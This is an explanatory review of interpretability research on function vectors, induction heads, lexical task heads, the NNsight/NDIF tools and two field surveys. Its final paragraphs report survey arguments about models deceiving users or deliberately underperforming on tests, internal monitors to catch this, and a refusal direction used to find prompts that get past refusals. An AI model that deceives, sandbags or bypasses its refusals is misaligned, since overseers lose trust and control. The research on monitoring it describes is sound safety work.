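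Geometric representations can also form when tokens get their structure only from the context. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome replicated work by Core Francisco Park and colleagues by giving the language model Llama-3.1-8B a random walk through a network of linked tokens. The model's average hidden states for those tokens came to mirror the layout of the network. This result alone does not show whether the model uses that geometry to make its predictions.

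Todd's models were trained only on algebra, and a large language model might solve the same problems differently. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Yukang Yang and colleagues, used simpler ABA and ABB patterns and described a three-stage circuit in large models. Some attention heads convert tokens into abstract variables, others continue the pattern over those variables, and a third set turns the result back into a token. Li and Webb's small models developed the first kind of head but not the other two, and applied the pattern in another way. So findings from a small model trained for a task may not fully apply to a large model, even on the same task.

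Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, connected this circuit to function vectors. Without examples, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA pattern 1% of the time. Adding a function vector, scaled up 25 times, raised this to 86%. Disabling the third-stage heads then reduced it to 13%, while disabling the second-stage heads reduced it only to 65%. The vector could largely replace the second stage, but its effect still depended on the third. Completing these patterns requires only choosing which of two tokens to repeat, so the experiment does not test whether large models also recognise identities or eliminate answers as Todd's models do.

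## Collaborators and joint work on copying, task representations, tools and surveys

Since 2024, Todd has also co-written five papers that other researchers led: two studies of attention heads, a paper on research software and two surveys. Four of his co-authors on these papers (Byron Wallace, Arnab Sen Sharma, Millicent Li and Aaron Mueller) had already worked with him and Bau on function vectors. Wallace is a computer science professor at Northeastern, and Sen Sharma and Li still listed Northeastern as their affiliation in March 2026. Mueller was a postdoctoral fellow there when he led the first version of the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). He had moved to Boston University by the time a journal published it in March 2026.

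Jannik Brinkmann, second author of the algebra paper, worked on that survey and on the software. His affiliations on these papers include Northeastern, TU Clausthal and, most recently, the University of Mannheim. Sheridan Feucht of Northeastern led a 2025 paper on how models copy text, after working with Wallace and Bau on words that span several tokens.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

An induction head copies one token at a time, which is enough to repeat a string exactly. It is less clear how such heads could help with translation, because "pommes de terre" and "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words by their meaning. They call these concept induction heads, and they call the familiar kind token induction heads.

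The title refers to a theory in psychology that people read by two routes, one that turns letters into sounds and one that goes straight from a written word to its meaning. Damage to the first can leave the second working. In 1966 two psychologists described a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

To find heads that copy meanings, the team used words that span several tokens. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". In a second version, different random tokens replace the whole first half, so the model has nothing to copy. The team patched each head's output from the first version into the second, at the last token before the final "w", and measured how much this raised the probability that the model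 would continue with "ax".

A head that copies only the next token would help to predict "w" at that position. If it also raises the probability of "ax" one step later, it is probably carrying the whole word. The head's concept copying score is

$$\mathrm{ConceptCopying}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid a_{\ell j} := a^{\text{first}}_{\ell j}) - P(c_2)\Big)$$

Here $C$ is a set of 1,024 names such as Paul Chambers, $c_2$ is a name's second token, and $a^{\text{first}}_{\ell j}$ is the head's output on the first version of the prompt. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of names and measures the next token.

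The team ranked the token heads and concept heads of four models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, and the two rankings had little overlap. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Earlier studies had found that models tend to store the meaning of a long word at its last token.

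Single heads had tiny effects in this test. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next head. Disabling many heads at once, by replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated text, gives better evidence.

For this test, Feucht and her colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and most of a parallel list, such as French words and their English translations, and asked for the last item. Other lists called for synonyms, antonyms, capital letters, or exact copies of English words or random tokens. In Llama-2-7b, disabling concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. Disabling token heads ruined the copying of random tokens but left the tasks that depend on meaning intact. The model could still copy English words with either set of heads disabled, as expected if either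 route is enough.

The team then disabled the top 32 token heads and asked the models to repeat whole passages, but the models paraphrased them instead. In a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", left out the aside "not without pleasure" and moved "a kind of opalescent light" to the end. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list comprehension.

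These are selected examples, and the team did not measure how often the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. In OLMo-2-7b's version of the Nabokov sentence, the narrator rereads the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Only Llama-3-8b's version of the code was equivalent to the original.

The separation was least clear in Pythia-6.9b, where disabling token heads also worsened performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion, so its two routes may be partly fused.

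Concept heads and function-vector heads are related. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also the strongest function-vector head by a large margin. But patching the two groups during translation had different effects. The team patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian into a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to write the Chinese for "child". When the team instead patched function-vector heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English.

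In translation, then, concept heads seem to supply the word, while function-vector heads supply the task. To explain their arithmetic on function vectors, Todd and colleagues had similarly suggested that one mechanism chooses a word and another transforms it.

### Why the wording of a prompt matters

Todd took his function vectors from prompts with worked examples, but people often tell a model what to do instead. Yang and colleagues asked whether a model represents a task the same way when the prompt describes it. Zhuonan Yang, Jacob Xiaochen Li and Francisco Piedrahita Velez contributed equally to the paper, and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University is its last author. Todd and Bau are the only authors from Northeastern.

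A model's accuracy depends heavily on how the user asks. On one set of antonym questions, Llama-3.1-8B was up to four times as accurate with some prompts as with others. The team compared two ways of prompting, instructions and examples, on 17 simple tasks, using 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Most of the main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Yang and colleagues converted each attention head's output directly into words, as a model does with its last hidden state. On "The capital city of Japan is", one head in layer 16 gave "cities" and "towns". On antonym prompts, another gave "opposite" and "reverse". They call these lexical task heads because their outputs describe the task. A head qualified if its top ten words included at least one from a prepared list on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style.

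On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples. The same head can also serve several tasks. The head that gave "cities" when the task was to name capitals gave "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, the team averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, scaled the averages up and patched them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". The effect was similar whether the averages came from instructions or examples. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not work. Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Because the patches were stronger than the heads' normal outputs, the experiment shows that the heads can trigger a task but not how much the model usually relies on them.

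Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more of these heads, and more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt had the same effect, and in 14 of the 17 tasks accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output. Boosting the heads also corrected the model's answers to some of the prompts it had failed. It made more of the model's retrieval heads, whose outputs contain the answer itself, produce the correct answer.

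Some failures seem to come from a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea both makes the Hwasong-6 missile and is the country it comes from, so that pair fits two tasks. Prompts with this pair activated the heads for naming a maker less and the heads for naming a country more.

The method also extends to a less artificial task. The team gave the model JavaScript problems and boosted the heads whose outputs mentioned Python. With a moderate boost, the model switched to Python 90% of the time, but when the boost was too strong, it only repeated the word "Python".

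In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lexical task heads were largely separate from the top 20 heads that produce function vectors. Guy Davidson and colleagues had found in 2025 that function vectors taken from instructions depend on mostly different heads from those taken from examples. A function vector therefore depends partly on how the user presents the task, while the lexical code is largely shared between instructions and examples.

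Todd's method selects heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang's selects them by the words in their output, so the two groups could do related jobs despite the small overlap. The experiments also don't show that those words explain the heads' effect. In the function vectors paper, a new vector that matched the antonym vector's top 100 words had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues patched in each head's whole output, which may contain much more than the words they could read.

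The word lists are another weakness. For translation into French, the list contains only names for the language, such as "French" and "français", so a head could qualify by promoting French in general. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are subjective, though they found comparable heads using lists written by several language models. They think these heads only partly explain how models represent tasks, and they have not shown that the explanation holds for tasks that are harder to name in a word or two.

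### Running experiments on a remote model

Commercial services rarely allow experiments like these, and running an open model instead requires enough hardware. A model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, so researchers must spread it over several machines.

In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available for part of that time, so the team suspects that cost and engineering kept people from using them.

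They offer NNsight, a programming library for writing experiments, and Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the service that runs those experiments. In one example, a researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons (single numbers inside the network) to 10. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

The researcher can write this on a laptop in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, without downloading the model's weights. NNsight first records the instructions as an intervention graph, a plan that specifies which values to take from the model, what to do with them and where to put the results. The plan cannot contain loops, so a change to layer 5 cannot depend on a value from layer 20 in the same run.

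Setting `remote=True` makes NNsight send the plan to NDIF, which already has the model in memory. NDIF runs the model, makes each change at the right point and sends back only the values the researcher asked to save. It splits the weights of a very large model over many processors, and the researcher doesn't have to change the code.

Many people can share one copy of a model this way, because each experiment changes only its own run, not the stored weights. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, let researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needed a separate copy. Petals, a service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send hidden states to the user and back whenever an experiment changes them. In the team's tests, NDIF was much faster than Petals for such experiments.

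They also compared NDIF with running NNsight on their own high-performance machine, using models of up to 66 billion weights. Sending an experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, but NDIF was still faster overall for models with at least 3 billion weights because it had already loaded them, which saved time.

NDIF cannot give researchers access to the internals of closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same design while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. They also warn that better access to models' internals could help people exploit weaknesses. Feucht and colleagues used NNsight for their copying experiments. When ICLR accepted the software paper in January 2025, Todd wrote that he was excited about the framework and "about the mission of NDIF in general".

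### Two surveys of the field

Mueller's survey covers how to choose which parts of a network to study, a problem common to all of this work. In the published version, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research lacks unity. Most studies devise their own tests and share no theory, and many never define the basic units of their explanations. This makes it hard to compare methods or measure progress.

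They propose organising the field around mediators, the parts of a network through which an input affects an output. A mediator can be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers measure how much a mediator matters by calculating its indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues did for attention heads.

The choice of mediator involves trade-offs. Researchers can test neurons one by one, but a single neuron often has no clear meaning. A direction that combines many neurons may be easier to interpret, but finding it usually requires training an extra component, such as the projection Todd and colleagues used to find subspaces in the algebra model.

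Mueller and colleagues argue that a good explanation uses few parts of the network, covers a wide range of cases, explains little besides the behaviour in question and stays faithful to the original model. Being easy for people to understand matters more for explaining a behaviour than for editing the model. They recommend searching for new kinds of mediator and shared tests suited to each goal. In the 2024 version, they also called for mediators that capture more sophisticated abstractions than the mostly linear ones in use.

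They illustrate why this matters with a model that refuses a request. It may have detected something toxic, or it may have reacted to the mention of a demographic group. The refusal looks the same either way, but only a model that detects toxicity is likely to behave well in new situations. When the preprint appeared, Todd wrote that researchers were "still trying to understand the right level of abstraction" and called causal methods promising. Bau had made much the same point about function vectors a few months earlier.

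The other survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), has 29 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. The text does not necessarily represent any one author's opinion, so it is weak evidence of what Todd thinks.

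The survey mainly argues that the field needs better methods, and clearer ideas of what to use them for, before it can deliver most of its practical benefits. Researchers still have no reliable way to divide a network into meaningful parts. Single attention heads, like single neurons, often do several unrelated things. The survey also criticises "streetlight interpretability", the habit of choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study, which makes the work look easier than it is. Finding antonyms and naming capital cities are tasks of this kind.

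Sharkey and colleagues argue that testing only a model's answers may miss dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. Evidence from inside the network could reveal this behaviour, and they think some tests using such evidence were already feasible in early 2025. Even a crude method that cannot tell whether a model is recognising deception or engaging in it could flag cases for closer study.

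They see monitoring and auditing as especially suitable uses, because most other machine-learning research already tries to control what models do, while few researchers study how models arrive at their answers. A monitor could watch a model's internal values during use and raise an alarm when its behavior has unusual internal causes. Developers could also use knowledge of a model's internals to find ways around its safeguards before attackers do. One group had already found a single direction that influences whether chat models refuse harmful requests, and another group used that direction to search for prompts that get past the refusal.

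Stronger assurances are much further off. To show that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave, researchers would need to get much better at both dividing networks into parts and describing what the parts do. Current methods are far from being able to prove mathematically that a large general-purpose system is safe. Existing proofs of this kind cover toy models, and even those took great effort.

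The survey also discusses how governments and companies could use such methods for oversight. They might help developers carry out the risk evaluations that the EU's AI Act requires for the most powerful general-purpose models, detect incidents that developers must report, and explain automated decisions to the people they affect. More speculatively, they could help check whether companies follow domestic rules or countries keep to a future treaty on AI. But Sharkey and colleagues concede that interpretability had so far produced few tools that made the most advanced systems safer in practice. Developers still mostly trained, tested and monitored those systems without relying on an understanding of their internals.
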